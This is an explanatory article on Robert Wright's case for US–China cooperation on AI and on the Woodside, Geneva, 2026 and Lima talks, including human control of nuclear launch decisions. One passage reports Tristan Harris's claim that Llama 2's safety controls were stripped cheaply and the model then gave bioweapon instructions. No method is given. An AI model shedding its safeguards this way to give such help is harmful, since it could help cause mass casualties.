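# Robert Wright's Nonzero on US–China AI dialogue and the Biden–Xi talks

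## Robert Wright's case for working with China on AI

Robert Wright is an American journalist and author who runs Nonzero (also styled NonZero), a newsletter and podcast about world affairs, technology and human psychology. Since 2023 he has argued there that the United States and China must cooperate to manage the dangers of artificial intelligence, and that Washington should repair its relations with Beijing to make this possible. Two official contacts between the governments in 2024 bear on his argument. On 14 May, US and Chinese officials held their governments' first meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva. On 16 November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

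### Wright and Nonzero

Wright wrote for magazines including *The New Republic*, *Time* and *The Atlantic* before he went independent. He co-founded the video-interview site Bloggingheads.tv in 2005, and his podcast, once called The Wright Show, took its current name in 2022. His books include *The Moral Animal*, on evolutionary psychology, and *Why Buddhism Is True*. The newsletter and podcast are named after his earlier book *Nonzero*, which argues that human history has been shaped largely by encounters in which one side can gain without the other losing.

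Wright came late to AI. He interviewed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in 1983 but missed the significance of the neural networks Hinton described to him, according to *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, a profile in *Fortune* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Forty years later, Wright was working on a book about cognitive empathy, the ability to see a situation from someone else's position, when he tried out GPT-4. He gave it a layered story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. It answered "schadenfreude", and Wright concluded that it could take another person's perspective. The book he eventually published in June 2026, *The God Test*, was about AI instead. In the *Fortune* interview, he called the idea of an existential AI race with China a "suicidal ideology", so his position has not softened since 2023.

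When Wright launched the paid version of NonZero Newsletter in January 2021, he called its mission the "Apocalypse Aversion Project", by which he meant getting humankind to confront together the large dangers of new technology. The newsletter's introductory page, *Politics, human nature, and tips on averting the apocalypse*, connects this mission to the newsletter's name. A non-zero-sum game is a situation that can end well for both sides or badly for both, depending on how they handle it. The page's examples are climate change, pandemics and arms races, including races in nuclear weapons, space weapons and AI.

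An arms race belongs on that list even though each side is trying to get ahead of the other, as a standard example from game theory shows. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), yet if both race, they get 1 each instead of 3. Both would therefore gain by holding back together, whereas in a zero-sum game such as chess no joint choice could leave both players better off. But neither side can safely hold back without some assurance that the other will too. A China hawk, someone who would rather confront or contain China than accommodate it, can accept all these numbers and still want to race, on the ground that China would cheat. Wright's case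 for better relations therefore rests heavily on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

Most of what Nonzero publishes on these matters appears in The Earthling, its regular Friday news round-up, which includes both Wright's own writing and joint work. NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning*, an August 2023 issue, opens with an essay on AI governance signed "RW", which gives Wright's own opinion. Wright and Andrew Day, a staff member, share the byline at the end of the issue and wrote the shorter items together. One of these items covers Paul Heer, a former intelligence officer who thought that summer's busy US–China diplomacy had achieved little because each government was waiting for the other to concede first.

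### The essay of June 2023

Wright set out his argument in full on 7 June 2023 in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), an essay that *The Washington Post* also ran in slightly different form. It begins with a Senate hearing held the month before, where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI could displace jobs and could "go quite wrong". Altman also asked for regulation, proposing that companies should need a federal licence to build powerful systems. Wright had noted in the week of the hearing, in *Will AI turn Trumpists into globalists?* (2023), that the request struck some of the senators.

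Wright first argues in the essay that people have reason for alarm even if they don't believe an AI might seize power and dispose of humanity, because the milder forecasts are bad enough. In *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War II*, a summary of the *Post* version, Wright (2023) lists four effects that he thought "pretty much guaranteed", whatever the technology's benefits. AI would cause waves of unemployment, help online partisans stir up tribal conflict, and give malicious hackers stronger tools. It would also equip what he called "mind hackers", people who lure the vulnerable into dark causes. In *Chances of averting apocalypse rise!*, Wright (2023) described himself as agnostic about rogue superintelligence and more concerned with immediate dangers.

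Wright wrote that Altman's licence and similar domestic measures "aren't enough" and that foreign policy had to be reoriented too. The four harms he listed do not establish this on their own, because a government can respond to unemployment or online tribalism with its own laws, whatever China does. The argument works better for harms that cross borders, which Wright emphasised more later in the year. In the September piece he put AI and biotechnology at the top of his list of perils because both spread so easily and because small groups, or even one person, could use them to do enormous damage. He cited Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who had claimed to senators that week that his team needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, a model Meta had released openly. Harris said the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon.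 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief, reportedly replied that such instructions were already on the internet. Wright accepted this but thought it would hold only for a while, as models grew more capable. If he is right, strict rules in one country offer little protection from a model released in another.

Wright argued that effective international regulation of AI would need "fine-grained and intrusive monitoring", and that governments would have to keep revising the rules as the technology changed. Both are much harder to arrange between countries in a cold war. He therefore asked whether AI, rather than "Cold War II", should be the organizing principle of US foreign policy. He wanted to return to something like the world of a couple of decades earlier, before American relations with China and Russia began to worsen.

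In support, he quoted Hinton, who thought responsible governance of AI impossible amid bitter US–China competition and cited the nuclear arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow as a precedent. That precedent only partly supports Wright's case. The two superpowers signed their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, during a thaw but long before the Cold War ended, and checked compliance with satellites and other remote means. Inspectors on each other's soil came with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when relations were improving fast. So rivals can agree to limits they can verify from a distance, but satellites can't show what a data centre is computing as they can show a missile silo. If AI rules need inspectors from the start, the 1987 treaty is the closer parallel, and it fits Wright's view that a better relationship has to accompany the rules.

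Wright compared the size of the policy change he wanted to the one George Kennan helped bring about. Kennan, an American diplomat, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* in 1947 under the byline "X", arguing that the United States should contain the Soviet Union. Containment became the basis of American policy for the rest of the Cold War. Wright wanted an equally large shift toward engagement, with China drawn into an international effort to guide AI. The comparison leaves out that the United States could begin containing the Soviet Union without Moscow's consent, whereas engagement can't succeed unless Beijing responds. Wright seems to have recognized this, since in August he asked whether the logic of putting AI first didn't apply to China too.

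That August essay also discussed a *Foreign Affairs* article by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They held that AI governance "can have no gaps", because a single badly governed country could undo the work of all the others, and they hoped Washington and Beijing could find areas of agreement on AI while remaining adversaries elsewhere. Wright praised the article but complained that it was not radical enough. If the stakes were as high as Bremmer and Suleyman believed, he wrote, cooperation on AI mattered far more than the issues dividing the two countries, and "a broader and deeper detente" was in order. Much of the disagreement over what AI talks can achieve is about whether governments can keep their other disputes separate, and readers who think they can will side with Bremmer and Suleyman.

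Before any official talks took place, Wright wanted an international system of AI rules that included China and that inspectors could monitor and governments could revise. He also wanted a general easing of hostility, which he regarded as the way to get that system. Wright (2023), in *Blinken's China damage control*, listed American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips among the causes of that hostility, since Beijing would naturally take them as a declaration of economic war. The same issue, published nine days after the essay, noted that Altman had since called for US–China cooperation on AI risks himself, and jokingly offered him Nonzero's consulting services at the usual rate. By Wright's measure, then, an AI meeting or a joint statement matters only if it brings monitored rules closer or makes the two governments less hostile.

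### The Woodside summit

The first chance to apply that measure came five months later, when Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, California, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco. Four days earlier, Patrick, Magnier and Wang had reported in the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. The report raised hopes of a joint statement. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control. But Bishop (2023) wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, the day before the summit, that a pledge would shock him, though he had heard that the two sides might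 agree to a working group on AI.

Bishop was nearly right. The presidents announced no ban but agreed that their governments would talk. Each government published a readout, or summary, of the meeting, with Washington emphasizing risk and Beijing emphasizing cooperation. ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* reproduces long passages of both. In the White House version, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through government talks. The Chinese version lists the "establishment of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI" among the meeting's results without tying it to risk or safety. In another passage of the Chinese readout, Xi places AI alongside climate change as an emerging field of common interest. Neither readout specifies who would attend the talks or what they would cover.

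The wider relationship improved a little. The two sides restored high-level military contacts, set up a working group on illegal drugs and agreed to more flights. Xi warned against a "zero-sum mentality", a phrase close to Wright's own vocabulary, and objected to framing the relationship as a competition. Biden insisted that the two countries were competing but said the competition must not veer into a new Cold War. He also said the United States would continue to prevent advanced technology from being used in ways that threatened its security, while Xi asked him to lift the sanctions.

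Specialists on China rated the result modestly. Jordan Schneider, who writes ChinaTalk, was "pretty pessimistic" about the AI talks. He thought Xi had no interest in substantive cooperation on big issues, and that starting and stopping working groups would not change this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) was warmer, calling the AI agreement "a modest deliverable". Matt Sheehan, who wrote the part on AI, disagreed with Wright on substance. He advised Washington to put exchanges of information and good practice ahead of binding agreements, because each country's domestic regulations were likely to matter more for safety than any treaty. On that view, talks can be worth holding even if they never lead to common rules, and they do not have to wait for a détente. This standard is much easier to meet than Wright's, but it leaves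 his worry about gaps unanswered, since two countries can learn a good deal from each other's regulations and still have no way to check that either enforces them.

Wright is not known to have commented on the Woodside agreement that week. The Earthling came out two days after the summit, and its lead essay, *The truth about Hamas* (Wright, 2023), was about how the Bush administration dealt with the group after its 2006 election victory. The issue's headings listed items on China's carbon emissions and growing nuclear arsenal but did not mention the summit. At about that time, Nonzero also released a podcast, *China's Overreach, America's Overreaction* (Wright, 2023), in which Wright spoke with the China scholar Susan Shirk, but they had recorded it on 23 October, more than three weeks before the presidents met.

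## The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi had promised at the Woodside summit to hold talks on AI, but they set no date or agenda. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first meeting, which took place at a Geneva hotel on 14 May. Roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times.

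### Delegations and agenda

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American team. Chhabra was responsible for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House foreign-policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which administers US export controls on chips, also sent officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies that took part: the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator.

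American officials kept expectations low. One said the talks would not aim at "any particular deliverables" and that he expected no joint statement, as Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*. The two sides would explain how they regulated AI at home, exchange views on international governance, and compare what they meant by "risk" and "safety". They could mean different things by these terms, since Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Beijing's rules on generative AI covered politically unacceptable content as well as technical failures.

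The day before the talks, a senior American official told reporters, "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral. The official also ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research. The talks, the official said, would let Washington complain directly about Chinese uses of AI that undermined American and allied security. A second official said the two countries were competing to shape the rules on AI but might find some that all countries could accept. Washington had also been pressing Beijing to promise that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but the officials would not say whether this would come up in Geneva.

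Beijing described the agenda differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to include export controls. A China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Capelouto's *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (2024), thought Beijing mainly wanted to be seen as a responsible power that could lead on international governance.

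There was therefore little for the two delegations to trade. China's main grievance was the export controls, which the United States had declared off limits before the talks. The Americans wanted to discuss technical dangers but had excluded the technical cooperation that might have made such a discussion attractive to China. The two sides could still exchange views on risks that worried them both, since this required no concessions.

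### The two readouts

Each government published a readout the next day, and both called the discussion constructive. According to the American readout, the delegations told each other how their governments were handling the risks of AI. The US delegation stressed that AI systems had to be safe, secure and trustworthy for rich and poor countries to benefit from them. It also "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), and wanted to keep lines of communication open as part of "responsibly managing competition".

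The Chinese version, in the official English of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), gives more space to development and global institutions. China said it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was ready to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards. It also stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI. The only joint points were that both sides recognized that AI brings opportunities and risks, and reaffirmed their commitment to what the presidents had agreed at Woodside.

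The two sides differed in emphasis over the United Nations, since the United States had sponsored a resolution on AI that the General Assembly adopted in March. But a UN process gives every country a say, while the United States had done much of its work on AI with allies and partners. On paper, the Chinese position is closer to Wright's because it calls for common international standards, though neither readout mentions the monitoring he thought such rules would need. Neither gives a date for a second meeting.

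### Nonzero's issue of 17 May

Nonzero covered the talks three days later in The Earthling, in an issue titled *Sam Altman's Very Good, Very Bad Week* (Wright and Day, 2024). They got one paragraph, the first of "Four AI Updates" well down the issue. The item is unsigned and the issue's byline names both Wright and Andrew Day, so the wording cannot be attributed to Wright alone. The other three updates were about a call by US senators for $32 billion in federal spending on AI, fighter jets flown by AI, and AI-generated news broadcasts made by supporters of the Islamic State.

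According to the item, the officials agreed that the risks of AI "call for international cooperation" and that the two countries should keep talking. The Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressures", a complaint the newsletter linked to the international coalition Washington had organized to keep advanced chips and related technology out of China. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, but the newsletter noted that their spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, "didn't cite any examples of such misuse".

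Most of Nonzero's account matches the official texts, but it contains some errors. It called Watson a State Department spokesperson, but she spoke for the National Security Council, so the accusation came from the White House. Her statement also referred to misuse of AI in general, "including" by China, while the newsletter mentioned only misuse by China. The newsletter was right that she gave no examples. Its wording of the Chinese complaint is milder than Beijing's own English text. It is close to the phrase "restrictions and pressure" in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, an Associated Press story published by PBS.

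A larger discrepancy concerns what the two sides agreed. Neither readout records a joint view that the risks of AI call for international cooperation. According to the Chinese readout, both sides recognized risks, and China offered on its own behalf to work on global standards. The American readout records only the United States' own wish to keep talking. Nonzero's sentence is a reasonable reading of the two together, but it makes the meeting sound more harmonious than the governments did. The item also treats the complaints unequally, giving background that makes China's understandable while pointing out that the American one lacks evidence. This fits Wright's general view of US policy, though the item doesn't say whether the talks were worth having.

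Wright is not known to have commented on Geneva under his own name. His signed essay at the top of the same issue is about OpenAI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its team working on how to control highly capable AI, had just resigned, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Wright used the company's new model, GPT-4o, which could hold a natural spoken conversation and see through a phone's camera, to argue that AI could disrupt society well before it matched human intelligence. It might put tutors and call-centre staff out of work, and companies might design artificial friends and therapists to be addictive. He thought people could adapt to any one of these changes, but that many arriving at about the same time could be dangerous, so it would be better if AI developed more slowly.

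Wright then declined to ask for a slowdown, which he called "a big political ask", especially given "the arms-race mentality fostered by America's growing Chinaphobic hysteria". He asked only that people who claimed to worry about AI stop opposing regulations merely because they might stifle innovation, and stop calling for vast new power plants to train the next models. The second request was aimed at Altman. The week before, Altman had said that he worried most about the speed of AI's social and economic impact, and in the same conversation that an energy shortage might hold back data centre construction.

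In 2023 Wright had argued that hostility between the two countries stood in the way of international rules. His May 2024 essay adds that it also stands in the way of domestic restraint, because any American proposal to slow down meets the reply that China won't. The second of the four updates contains an example: Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, defended the $32 billion by saying that China would "inevitably get ahead of us" if it invested and the United States did not. If Wright is right, talks with Beijing that weakened this reply could be useful even without producing a treaty. The Geneva meeting was unlikely to weaken it, because the meeting was closed and its public record consists largely of two complaints. Wright did not make that connection himself, and his essay never mentions Geneva.

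In a podcast released with the issue, Wright talked to Liron Shapira, an activist who wants to pause AI development. According to Wright, they discussed the OpenAI resignations and how plausible the more extreme predictions of AI doom are.

### A precedent or a failure

A week after the meeting, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, assessed the talks favourably in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). He conceded that the participants were mid-level officials and that both governments had set low expectations. But relations had been tense for months, and he thought that meeting at all was a good sign and "an important precedent" for later talks, which could reduce the risk of miscommunication. He also saw some common ground, because both countries had supported non-binding international statements on AI safety and on military AI. *Talks open window for cooperation*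 (Xu and Yang, 2024) quoted experts who were similarly hopeful that the two countries could use the dialogue to learn from each other's regulation, but the article appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper with an interest in presenting the dialogue as a success.

Harjani's optimism was qualified. He thought it "impossible to fully compartmentalise" AI from the rest of the relationship, expected export controls to hang over any further talks, and warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. His view is closer to Wright's than to Bremmer and Suleyman's. On the day of the Geneva meeting, Biden also announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors, which lends Harjani's view some support.

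Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Geneva meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress" because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Four of the six Chinese bodies on the White House's list of participants deal with science, industry, planning or the internet, which slightly complicates his explanation. But a diplomat led the Chinese team, and the Chinese readout gave prominence to American restrictions, which fits Singer's account.

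Singer's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Wright's. He called a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable", and wanted talks confined to extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. Officials might compare ways of organizing "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without disclosing their prompts or any sensitive biological knowledge. He thought this could work in 2026, although it had not in 2024, because China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, had run its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled those his company had found. If Singer is right, the obstacle in Geneva was partly a gap in technical understanding, which can narrow even while relations remain bad.

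The former US officials cited in Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, made the more self-interested case that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A single meeting can provide that insight even if nothing follows, but its value as a precedent depends on further talks. Geneva showed that such a meeting was possible and was meant to open a channel, but the two governments held no second round in the remaining eight months of Biden's term. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article calling for the two countries to work together on AI safety, noted that they had gone two years without another formal dialogue on AI.

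### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. In September, US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, which China's commerce ministry described as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Security officials and diplomats had handled AI in Geneva, but trade negotiators now discussed it alongside tariffs. This makes AI easier to include in a larger bargain, but it also makes the dialogue more vulnerable to trade disputes.

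The formal agreement came out of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official versions, which are nearly identical. The governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which appears in its text, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

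Some observers compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

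The November round was supposed to fill in such details. Negotiators had run short of time in September and left the specifics for then, a Chinese participant told Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the round by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account proposed three tasks:

- agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and grade risks by severity
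- settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what follows if it fails to report them
- bring more countries into the discussion

The second task exposes the channel's main weakness, which is that it relies on each government to report its own accidents. A government may prefer to hide an accident that embarrasses it or shows a rival how advanced its models are. Penalties for not reporting would help only if the other side could detect unreported incidents. That requires some of the monitoring Wright had called for in 2023, and neither government has announced any. The third task repeats what China had wanted in Geneva. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that, two days after the Washington agreement, China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue with the United States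 but again said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

American aims had changed further since 2024. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what Singer had recommended and more concrete than the exchange of perspectives in Geneva, but well short of common rules. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to a fuller text of the same story on ChinaTechNews.com.

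Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that Monday, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the disagreements over AI chips as unresolved despite the show of warmth.

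Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the official round as set for November. Abiri suggested that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By 5 December there was no public report that the round had taken place or that either government had called it off. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

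## The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the APEC summit. Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier, and the two presidents did not meet again before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

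The presidents signed no separate document, so the Lima statement consists of this one sentence and its Chinese counterpart. The two governments had described the results of Woodside and Geneva differently, but this time China's readout recorded the same affirmation. The American sentence doesn't mention AI. It is a statement about AI only because it comes between a sentence on the risks of AI systems and another in which the presidents stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Read literally, it also covers much simpler machinery, such as a launch trigger wired to a seismic sensor.

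Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the United States and China had never made such a statement before, according to the White House transcript. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he didn't think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control was a straightforward principle to build on. He called the statement nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help governments avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which concerns how many weapons each side has and where it deploys them.

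### How the two governments reached it

The United States had already promised more than this in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, in which it joined Britain and France in pledging to maintain human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, quotes the pledge in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) and notes that it doesn't mention AI either. He adds that a draft of an American declaration on responsible military AI contained similar language, but that the published version doesn't refer to nuclear weapons.

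The United States then tried to get China and Russia to make the same promise. On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States would welcome a similar statement from both countries. In July China suspended official arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In September, at a conference in Seoul, it declined to endorse a document on military AI that repeated the 2022 wording about informing and executing nuclear decisions. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions "months of reported resistance" by China to any nuclear arms talks.

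When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed since Seoul, he left that for the Chinese to explain and said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one. He gave more detail in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), writing that the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate and that Chinese officials were "inherently sceptical" of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing had to distance itself somewhat from Moscow to agree. The wording may have helped too, since China had rejected a formula about informing and executing decisions in Seoul and accepted one about the decision alone in Lima. Neither government has given this as the reason.

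Unofficial talks may also have helped lead to the Lima statement. In Track II dialogues, experts and former officials discuss a problem without negotiating for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had held one on AI and national security since 2019. Sullivan called such talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact between governments, and he did not credit them with the statement.

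### What the sentence covers

Shanahan describes the decision to use a nuclear weapon as the end of a long process. American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems that support this work. The Lima sentence covers only the decision, so its effect depends on where in the process AI is used.

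The wording rules out an AI system that detects an attack, chooses targets and launches missiles on its own, because no human has made the decision. It is less clear about a system that a leader switches on during a crisis, with orders to retaliate if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, although by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. If an AI replaced those officers, a government could argue that the leader had made the decision by switching the system on. Critics could answer that the leader had no control over whether the conditions for launch had really been met.

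Now suppose the AI system only advises a president, reporting that missiles are on their way and recommending a launch. If the president plans to fire before the incoming missiles land, there may be only minutes to decide. The Lima sentence permits the recommendation, since the president can still refuse it, but refusing may be hard in practice. People under stress tend to trust a machine's judgement over their own, which is known as automation bias. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) that an algorithm may also give commanders a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. The two governments have not publicly said whether "human control" requires only that a human give the order, or also that the president have enough time and information to reject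 the advice.

An AI system can also go wrong much earlier, by mistaking something harmless in satellite or radar data for an attack. Everyone later in the process may then act sensibly on false information. The Lima wording doesn't restrict such a system, because a human still makes the decision. Shanahan's article is mainly about this kind of indirect influence, and he points out that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see.

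A very accurate warning system can still produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year and wrongly reports an attack in one out of every 1,000. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and that the system would always detect it. It will then raise about one false alarm a year and one true alarm every thousand years, so any given alarm is about a thousand times more likely to be false than true. A president who has heard only that the system is 99.9 per cent accurate may think an alarm is far more likely to be true than false.

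In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His job was to assess the warning, and others would have decided whether to launch. A government could replace an officer in his position with software and still comply with the Lima sentence on human control. The 2022 pledge would make that harder, because it covers actions critical to informing the decision. The presidents' remark in Lima about developing military AI prudently applies to warning systems, but it doesn't prohibit anything specific.

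### Definitions, verification and binding force

Much of the uncertainty in these cases arises because neither readout defines control or specifies when a decision begins. In *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024), published five days after the meeting, the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed the statement as a step towards AI safety. But the group pointed out that the statement was not binding, that a formal agreement would have to define autonomy, and that ideally every nuclear state would take part.

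Neither side can check what the other is doing. Sullivan acknowledged in 2026 that verification is harder with AI than with missiles, since it is hard to count algorithms or discover everything one can do. The Lima pledge is especially hard to verify because an inspector would need access to the other side's nuclear command system. Any government has good reason to refuse, since an adversary who understood the system might learn how to disable it. Even a successful inspection would soon be out of date, because engineers can change the software the next day.

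The statement had no legal force, and Trump was about to succeed Biden. Asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not."

These weaknesses matter less if neither side wants to break the promise. In an ordinary arms race, each side gains by racing, whatever the other does. Governments have much less reason to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, because it could start a war they never chose. The Center for AI Policy thought agreement on other autonomous weapons would be far harder, since faster reactions can win battles and an army that abstains gives up an advantage. On this view, the Lima statement can hold without inspectors. But the presidents gave up little that they wanted, so it is weak evidence that the two countries can cooperate on AI when doing so requires them to give up an advantage.

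However, a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has a motive to automate retaliation, so that it would happen even if they were killed. Each side would then badly want to know whether the other had done this, and the Lima statement provides no way to find out.

Sullivan defends the statement more for the process that produced it than for its content. In 2026 he conceded that it might sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", but said there was no such thing with the Chinese government on weighty security matters. He thought the long negotiation showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing hard. Semafor's *expansions and contractions* called the Lima meeting "largely symbolic" but the agreement on AI unexpected. Shanahan also found the agreement encouraging, though he described it and the wider consensus around it as "only opening moves". Sullivan's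 defence is reasonable, but the statement will be worth much more if the two governments build on it.

### Nonzero's coverage

Wright is not known to have given an opinion on the Lima statement. *Our First Trump 2.0 Test (and How to Pass It)* (Wright, 2024), the Earthling issue of 15 November, lists an item called "Biden goes nuclear", but the issue came out the day before the presidents met, so the item can't be about their statement. The following week's issue, *Pete Hegseth's Islam Problem* (Wright, 2024), lists items on an "AGI Manhattan Project" and a nuclear warning from Vladimir Putin, but none on Lima. The Putin item reports that Russia had lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons after Biden let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russian territory.

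None of the post titles for the rest of the year in NonZero Newsletter's *Sitemap* (2024) refers to the statement. Three days after the summit, Wright recorded a podcast with the psychologist Paul Bloom, *Elon vs Bluesky, Jake Paul vs Tyson, AI vs World Peace* (Wright and Bloom, 2024). Its chapter headings do not refer to the statement either, although one chapter is about whether the military-industrial complex has conquered the AI industry.

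Wright's guest Nathan Labenz raised the statement in a conversation about AI and China recorded for Wright's podcast on 26 November (Wright and Labenz, 2024). Labenz's own AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, released the whole discussion as *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* About an hour in, Labenz said he would be remiss not to celebrate the presidents' statement "that we will not put AI in the nuclear chain of command". He called it "the absolute minimum" to hope for from sensible leaders, but still a positive step. The transcript has an "Mhmm" in the middle of this, presumably from Wright. Labenz then moved on to Chinese AI safety groups and the chance that Trump might make a deal. When Wright next spoke at length, he discussed what a deal with China on AI would look like, and he didn't return to the nuclear statement.

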